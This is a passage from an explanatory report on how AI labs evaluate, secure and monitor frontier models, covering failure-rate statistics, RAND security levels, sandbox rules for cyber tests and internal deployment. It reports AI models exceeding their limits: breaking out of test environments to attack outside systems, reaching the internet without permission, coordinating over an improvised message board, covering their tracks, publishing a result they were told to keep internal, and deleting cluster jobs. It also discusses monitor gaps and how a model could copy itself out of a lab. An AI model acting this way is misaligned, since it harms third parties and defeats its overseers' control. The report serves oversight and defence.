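The bound is only an upper limit, so after a thousand clean runs the true failure rate may be 0.3%, far lower, or zero. To rule out more than one failure in a million uses, a lab needs three million clean runs. An expert who held 50 test conversations a day would take more than 160 years to complete them. Only automated tests can reach such numbers, and only where software can reliably detect whether the model has failed.

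As many as 3,000 failures in a million uses might be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they give someone useful help with a pathogen. A safer model can also do more harm in total than the one it replaced if people use it more. Anthropic tested its models on single requests that involved a clear risk of self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 98.6% of the time, so the share of bad responses halved from 2.8% to 1.4%. If both models failed at these rates in real use and people sent the newer one twice as many such requests, the number of bad responses would stay the same.

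A defender of current practice can reply that labs use more than one safeguard. If a monitor catches 99% of the failures that get past the model's own training, 3,000 possible failures become 30. This is the best argument for layered safeguards, and it holds when the layers fail for different reasons. If the same unusual requests cause both the model and the monitor to fail, the monitor may catch far fewer than 99% of the cases that matter.

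### When the test differs from real use

The bound holds only if the test runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use, and tests often meet neither condition.

The number of runs in a report can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A thousand runs may consist of ten prompts with a hundred small variations each. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a prompt, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 0.3%.

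Missing situations are a more serious problem, because extra runs of the same tests do not reveal them. Suppose that 1% of real use happens in situations the tests leave out, and that the model always fails there. Every test run could be clean, and a million uses would still produce 10,000 failures, over three times the supposed maximum. That maximum is valid only for the situations tested.

Anthropic found a gap like this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on operating a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the model went along with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. The earlier Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same setting.

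A further difficulty is that attackers do not choose their requests at random. Someone who finds an input that works can reuse and share it, so the failure rate in an attack may be close to 100% even if the rate across ordinary requests is tiny. Red-teamers also look where they expect to find weaknesses, so their failure to find one is stronger evidence of security than the same number of ordinary requests without a failure. How much stronger depends on their skill, time and access, which no formula like 3/n accounts for. The 3,000 hours that Anthropic reported measure effort and cannot be converted into a failure rate.

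Labs can narrow the gap by taking their tests from real use. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, another model simulates their replies, so the new model can depart from the original conversation without touching a real system. This covers situations that no tester would have invented. It cannot cover uses of a new model that people have yet to discover, and an inconsistent simulated reply may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

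### What a good score leaves out

A test can use realistic requests and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is largely about this problem in tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. According to the paper, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, so the claim can be no more reliable than those tests.

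Refusal rates are one of the main measures the paper criticizes. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would also turn away people in crisis who need support or directions to human help. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic thinks a flat refusal is rarely the right response in biology and cybersecurity either. A model should help with legitimate questions and withhold the operational details that would make harm easier. The paper therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A lab can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so either rate is hard to interpret alone.

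The paper also criticises tests that use a single prompt and response. People often approach a harmful request gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may give a bad answer by the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which each question may look harmless but together they reveal that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic's alternative is to have one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

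Requiring every response in a conversation to be acceptable is a much stricter standard than judging responses one at a time. If a model had a 1% chance of a bad response at each turn, independently of the others, it would give at least one bad response in about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. The rates may be higher in real conversations, because earlier turns can make a later failure more likely.

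Evidence from outside the labs supports the criticism. Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest, attacked 15 leading models with single prompts and with longer conversations. The models ranked differently under the two methods. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% with conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. A lab therefore needs both tests, because a model that does badly on one may do well on the other.

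Having people grade longer conversations is expensive, so labs use AI models as judges. Business Standard reports that Anthropic found these judges can overlook harmful content and favour longer answers or models from their own developer. A judge might pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Missed failures also make clean results weaker evidence. If a judge detects only half of all failures, a thousand runs without a reported failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.6%, twice the usual bound. Anthropic recommends checking AI judges against human experts before relying on their scores.

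The paper also recommends that developers record the exact set-up of each test and report statistical uncertainty. The set-up can change results substantially. In Cisco's tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks roughly in half. Uncertainty matters most when scores are close. On the self-harm requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7% and Opus 4.5 98.6%. With a thousand independent test requests, each score would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, so a 0.1-point gap would give no reason to call one model safer than the other.

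## How do labs secure models, training runs and test environments?

Safeguards such as filters and refusal training work only while the lab controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy without the filters and train the refusals away. Since 2026, labs have also had to keep their own models from breaking out of the systems they run on.

### What labs protect, and from whom

Model weights are an attractive target for theft because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. The nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

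An attacker who reaches the training systems could change how the finished model behaves by altering the data or the rewards, without stealing anything. Labs also hold customer data, which OpenAI lists among its critical assets along with model weights. Test environments contain less worth stealing, but labs run models there with safeguards switched off.

Research know-how is harder to guard than models, training runs or test environments. Weights are a single digital object, whereas a training method exists in documents, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal such a method.

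Possible attackers range from hobbyists and criminal gangs to intelligence agencies. Insiders are a particular worry because they already have access, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they are a significant risk. A lab's own model resembles an insider because it has legitimate access to the machines it runs on. It can also write code, and the lab may run it thousands of times. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats protections against theft as also protecting against a model copying itself out of the lab, but notes that RAND did not design its security levels for that purpose.

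### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. With the experts' help, they estimated which attackers could use each method, then assigned countermeasures to five security levels. A lab at one level should also have the countermeasures from all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the lab does |
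|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restricts access to sensitive data and keeps a record of who used it |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeps weights only on servers, logs all sensitive use, brings in outside reviewers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Lets staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard; has two independent layers of security |
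| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolates the weights, limits in hardware how fast data can leave, has four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keeps weights on a fully separate network except in production use; has eight independent layers |

The levels are expert estimates, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab can also follow most of a level's measures and remain exposed, for example if staff guard the main copy of the weights but forget a second copy on a research server.

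SL2 does not cover insider threats, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes a standard for AI data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that proven technology is enough to build very secure centres for running models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tight physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab with millions of online customers could not simply move its main service into one.

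### Which level do labs claim?

Google gives the clearest answer. For models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+". This adds measures to SL2, such as background checks and a team dedicated to insider risk, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, earlier versions recommended plain SL2. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that can automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

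These levels are less binding than they look. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so outsiders can't check the company against those lists item by item. Google may also accept weaker security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. This has some logic, since securing one model does little good if thieves can steal an equivalent one elsewhere. But if every lab reasoned this way, they could all end up with security as weak as that of the least careful lab.

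Google justifies stopping at 2+ in biology by arguing that the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. They probably couldn't steal it themselves, but a more capable thief could publish the weights or lose control of them, and Google says a leak could be highly damaging.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, does not give a RAND level for the company's own security. Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This is hard to place on RAND's scale because the company doesn't say which attackers it leaves out. Its recommendations for the industry are more specific. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they name SL4 and cover insiders up to and including the chief executive.

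Anthropic's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres, because it was building more of its own. It is also testing how staff would work on isolated networks. In May it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much they reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

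Anthropic thinks its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It says it expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its largest security goal is not due until July 2027, which may be too late.

OpenAI's governance framework cites ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors check whether controls worked over a period of time. It does not mention RAND's levels. The certification and audits are useful because people outside the company do the checking. But they follow general business standards, and passing them doesn't show whether the weights would survive an attack by a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

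### How a security review works

Security reviewers trace how an attacker could reach something valuable and check what would stop them at each step. For model weights, reviewers need to know where every copy is, which machines can read it, and which people or programs can use those machines.

Labs then try to reduce the number of people with access to model weights. An account with standing access keeps its permission even when its owner doesn't need it, so anyone who takes over the account gets that permission too. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. A partial solution is to let researchers use a model through a narrow interface that never gives them the weights. OpenAI limits how quickly staff can make requests through such interfaces and regularly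 reviews who has access.

Controls on outbound traffic matter because a thief who gets in still has to get the weights out. Copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but about 231 days if hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, which gives the lab much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Supporters thought a lab could apply it without much inconvenience, while critics thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

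Such a limit does much less to contain a model that attacks other systems, because the commands for an attack may total only a few kilobytes. To contain such a model, a lab has to restrict where traffic can go as well as how much can leave. OpenAI restricts outbound connections by default when it runs models.

Isolation limits the damage from a break-in. Reviewers look for shared services, since a flaw in one can let an attacker move between the systems that use it. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI redrew its network boundaries in August 2026 so that an attacker who takes over one job cannot reach the internet or internal networks from that job alone.

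Logs help only if they are complete and someone examines them. RAND recommends logging all sensitive uses of weights at SL2, adding automatic searches for unusual behaviour at SL3, and protecting the logs in hardware at SL4 to keep intruders from erasing evidence. Anthropic aims to be keeping central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for threats from both people and models.

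OpenAI and Google both use penetration tests, in which people attack the system with the lab's permission. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, paying it well, showing it the design and code, and having it play the part of an insider.

Reviewers also check how staff would respond to an incident. A lab can contain an incident quickly even if it was slow to detect it, as happened when a few contractors at data-labelling companies gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, but that it learned through an outside tip and the access route had been open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

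### Anthropic's hardening effort of April 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale older access controls could not handle, and the company was adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed capacity could protect it.

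The company made security its priority, ahead of research where necessary, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Staff reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. They also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolation around jobs, and improved monitoring of individual machines.

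Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are sensible for such an effort, since they stop a team from leaving just because a deadline has passed. Anthropic set the criteria itself and did not list them in its account, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

The effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most evaluations, automated systems reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside tester's set-up mistakenly gave them internet access.

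Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. That is fair for its own network, since the models never had to break out of it. But the company had supplied the models with their cyber safeguards removed, and it accepts that the incidents reflect a failure of operational security. It had protected its own systems without making sure that the outside environments it sent its models to were equally safe.

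A supplier's mistake can also affect several labs at once. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the outside testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### The August rules for cyber evaluations

Capability tests often use models without their safeguards, so preventing harm depends more on the test environment. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and that the company later concluded these safeguards would probably have prevented the breach.

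Anthropic found that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new rules. By September, Anthropic was calling these rules "requirements", and it follows them itself.

By default, a cyber evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and testers should keep that service's access keys outside the sandbox. They must check this configuration before every evaluation, which addresses the mistake behind the July incidents.

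Testers should also ask the model to look for weaknesses, first by studying the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. They do this under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Even if 100 attempts all fail, the model could still escape about 30 times in a thousand runs, although the rate should be lower when it hasn't been told to escape.

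Another rule requires testers to confirm that the task is solvable. If the target is offline or the task is impossible, a model may look for another way to succeed and leave the permitted area.

The prompt must set out which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, as instructions rather than claims about the environment. In the July incidents, testers told Claude it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if the sandbox turns out to have a connection.

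A monitor configured with the permitted scope must track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the run. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic built its own version while its evaluations were paused, and that version blocks suspicious actions before they take effect.

Live monitoring matters most when a test needs the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test. The institute's staff had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped. Anthropic says that when unreleased models are tested with internet access, it will work with evaluators to find out whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the scope of the test.

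The rules are specific enough for a tester to follow, and each addresses a plausible way an evaluation could go wrong. Enforcement is weaker, because outside testers carry out the checks and the rules do not provide for Anthropic to inspect the results. The rules also did not at first cover partners who used Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, for purposes other than evaluation. Anthropic was still writing similar rules for them.

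While its evaluations were paused, Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used faulty configurations, but none of these led to a breach outside the sandbox. The results are encouraging for the sandbox software, but they also show that Anthropic, like outside testers, made mistakes in setting it up.

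### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on test environments

OpenAI focused its changes on its own research clusters. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models on those clusters in jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then decided job by job what could resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model.

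Many of OpenAI's measures resemble Anthropic's from April. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and expanded its security logs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the strictest controls apply to Astra and other cyber-related work. OpenAI kept a large RL run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August, when it met the new requirements. The hold suggests that OpenAI was willing to enforce its requirements on work it cared about.

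Google's framework has much less on this subject. It deals mainly with protecting weights and safeguarding deployed models, and its sections on mitigations do not set rules for isolating evaluations. The nearest provision is an example measure for Security Level 2+, processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox. Google published the framework in April 2026, before the summer's incidents made test environments an obvious concern.

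## What is checked before a lab uses a model internally?

A lab's staff usually get a new model well before the public does, and some models are never released. Staff and automated agents use these models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. In this internal deployment, the lab's newest and least familiar models have access to the company's own code and computers, often with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have.

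When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff were already using the model heavily. Anthropic's main worry was that a model with this much access might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. According to thezvi, Anthropic also considers the risk that a model could poison the training data of future models, which could pass its faults on to them.

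In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, predicted that labs would be the first to use the most advanced systems. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* adds that labs may never release some systems, since they can use them to speed up their own research out of sight of competitors and regulators.

Safeguards can be missing by mistake as well as by design. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still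 had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

### Is release still the right checkpoint?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks checks before release now come too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training.

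METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI with medical devices. Testing before release makes sense for a medical device because it mainly endangers the people who use it after it goes on sale, but thieves can steal an unreleased AI model and employees can misuse it.

Release still matters a great deal for harms that depend on how many people can use a model. Millions of anonymous customers are more likely than a few thousand employees to include someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Release is also easier to police because it happens on a known day and outsiders notice it, whereas internal use may start with a few testers using a version that changes every few days.

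A check before internal use also relies on less evidence than a later one, because staff learn a lot about a model by working with it. This is a good reason to start with a few closely supervised users, but not to skip the check.

Strict rules for release can make matters worse if rules for internal use are loose. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative draft note, warns that delaying release widens the gap between the models a lab has and those everyone else has. The note supports delaying release only if AI development slows down too.

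When a lab should check a model depends on the harm. Hobbhahn is right that a check at release comes too late for theft, misuse by insiders and damage by the model itself, and OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. For misuse by the public, release remains the most important barrier. Labs therefore need to check models both before internal use and at release. Even a check before internal use would miss harm during training, which a written safety case for each large training run could help to address.

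### What labs say they require

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testers had finished their tests before or after broad internal use, meaning normal use by many teams. The answers included one "before" and one "after". The institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

When the institute asked what testing companies require before broad internal use, OpenAI chose none of the standard answers. It wrote that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks. If such a model could also work alone for long periods and was inclined to cause trouble, it might copy itself out of the lab or sabotage research. OpenAI said it was speeding up work on evaluations, safeguards and procedures, which is more a plan than a requirement. Its Preparedness Framework is firmer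 and requires safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a model at that level, in case the model does not act as OpenAI intends.

When asked about safeguards, Anthropic said it takes a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the filter, the type of harm and the use. That may well be true, but outsiders couldn't use this answer to check whether the company had broken a rule.

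Z.ai was much more specific, saying that it has formal risk management for internal use, though with less stringent requirements than for release. It also said it filters for misuse, keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai to compare with these answers.

Google DeepMind's framework covers internal use once a model reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness (roughly, the ability to avoid detection and understand its own circumstances). The company then considers the risks of high-stakes internal uses and adds safeguards if it finds them unacceptable. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give the authorities summaries where appropriate. The institute found no public plan for monitoring or controlling internal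 use at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Most of these commitments concern what happens while staff are using a model. They give little detail about what a lab must establish before that use begins.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which limited internal use under monitoring revealed faults in a model that the company's tests had missed. The model could work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture posed by Paul Erdős.

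Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. This model, which OpenAI had not released, often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits staff had set. Staff had told the model to share one result only inside the company, but it published the result on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

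OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then retested the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and said it had seen no serious breach of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

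The case supports OpenAI's view that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that it is better to find faults while a model has few users than when it has millions. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are good enough, because OpenAI gave no figures for the repeat test, a model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and staff already knew about the situations they were testing.

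Learning from limited use also depends on the first failures being small. In this case, a model published something it shouldn't have. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation.

### Anthropic's Model 2

If a lab never releases a model, checks tied to release never take place. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Staff were still using Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks, and Anthropic found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many kinds of internal work.

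Anthropic reviews models before staff use them. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one before release and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. With Model 2, as an extra precaution, Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls.

Anthropic had tried a more structured review with Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a personal wiki's summary of the model's system card, for 24 hours Anthropic kept the model out of tools that would let it act by itself, while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Among other things, the team looked for attempts to copy the weights out of the lab and for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities. It also replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents.

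A day is long enough to find obvious faults, and replaying real requests makes the test more like the work the model will do. But a day is too short to show how a model behaves over days or weeks, when OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble. thezvi was glad that Anthropic had a review at this stage, but suggested that if internal use is the greatest danger, the main review should come before widespread internal use. He accepted that this would be expensive. Researchers have to work with an older model during the review, and a competitor may not wait.

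Outsiders learned about Model 2 when Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August. The report covered the period up to 15 July, so by then staff had been using the model for at least a month. The disclosure was still valuable, because a lab that reported only on models it released would have had no reason to mention Model 2.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its general rating for this kind of risk to "low". Anthropic said the incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Incidents that had already happened, rather than a review before internal use, therefore led Anthropic to raise the rating.

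### How much internal use do labs monitor?

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all "standard" internal deployments of coding agents, including the agents' reasoning and actions. It did not say how much internal use falls outside that description.

Anthropic's automated monitors review between a small fraction of one per cent and all of a model's output, depending on the kind of use. Some internal use is not monitored. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, roughly half of the text from internal agents goes to the more thorough of its two monitors. Researchers then examine about 50 of the most worrying cases by hand each week.

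Anthropic discovered a gap in its monitoring when an agent deleted many jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The monitoring did not cover the employee who had started the work, so the company learned about the agents only from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

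A METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic was already relying on the system despite knowing of worse weaknesses.

### Are labs running models without safeguards?

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that labs have not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he did not name one. He also doubted that the evaluations labs publish before release represent the conditions in which they have used their models. His GovAI colleague Sam Manning added that the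 agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks, which makes it harder to rely on records afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged that safeguards were off in the tests behind their July incidents, and Anthropic said that its usual monitoring was missing too. These were capability tests, so they don't show that employees do their everyday work with unprotected models, and OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents is evidence against the broadest reading of Chan's claim. The usual reason for removing safeguards in a capability test is that a filter that blocks answers can hide a model's ability. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring that blocks nothing, so a lab can leave it on during a test.

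### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how they review these risks when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they don't have to publish the summaries. The law doesn't require a model to pass any test before staff can use it.

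A company's own framework therefore determines much of what the law means in practice. OpenAI applies its governance framework's process to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones. For internal models, the process considers only risks from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework covers their other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

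In the EU, the AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that put a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act says these duties should not apply to a model a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear how this applies to a model like Model 2. Anthropic doesn't sell it, but staff use it to write code and produce data, some of which may end up in products the company sells.

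*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies this kind of uncertainty about scope as one of three gaps in American and European rules. Another is that the rules check compliance at particular times. A lab may keep training a model after staff start using it, so a summary that is accurate when the company sends it may soon describe a version nobody uses.

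## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about the checks?

In 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on one route to its models for almost a year. An incident shows what a lab's checks did in one case, which may differ from what its policies describe. In several of the cases below, the lab had a check that could have caught the problem but was not using it on the activity that went wrong.

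| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | How long that took | Check that should have caught or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no biological-weapons filters on contractors' use | May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic | About 11 months | A test that the filters work on every route to the models |
| Anthropic: a model attacks an outside system during a test | January 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About seven months | Confirmation that the test environment is offline; live monitoring |
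| Anthropic: three more models do the same | From April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident | Up to about three months | Confirmation that the test environment is offline; live monitoring |
| OpenAI: agents breach an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear, but OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency | Limits on where agents can connect; live monitoring |
| OpenAI: agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days for OpenAI | Action on earlier alerts; live monitoring |
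| OpenAI: a model in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | Under 15 minutes | The automatic stop, which failed |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline.

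On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' activity disabled a shared internal service. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

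The repair dealt with the damaged service but not with the behaviour that had damaged it. Some staff had known about the message board since May, and the responders of 27 June also knew, but the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 July did not. OpenAI's detection had worked well enough to give a warning, but the warning did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from restarting.

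The staff who let the June run continue had a possible innocent explanation for the scanning, because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. That explanation was much weaker once agents had taken control of OpenAI's own service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

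Anthropic found a similar problem with its alerts. Its automated monitors flagged faulty RL environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

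OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual activity on its internal network, which had not contributed to the breach. Staff did not see a connection to Hugging Face until the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

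None of OpenAI's checks detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of it only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after investigating the alert, but took until 23 July to shut down the group of research models that had driven the attack. Six days later, staff found and shut down another version from the same group, which shows that a company can't stop a model quickly unless it knows where all the copies are running.

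### Would monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI did not run its AI monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

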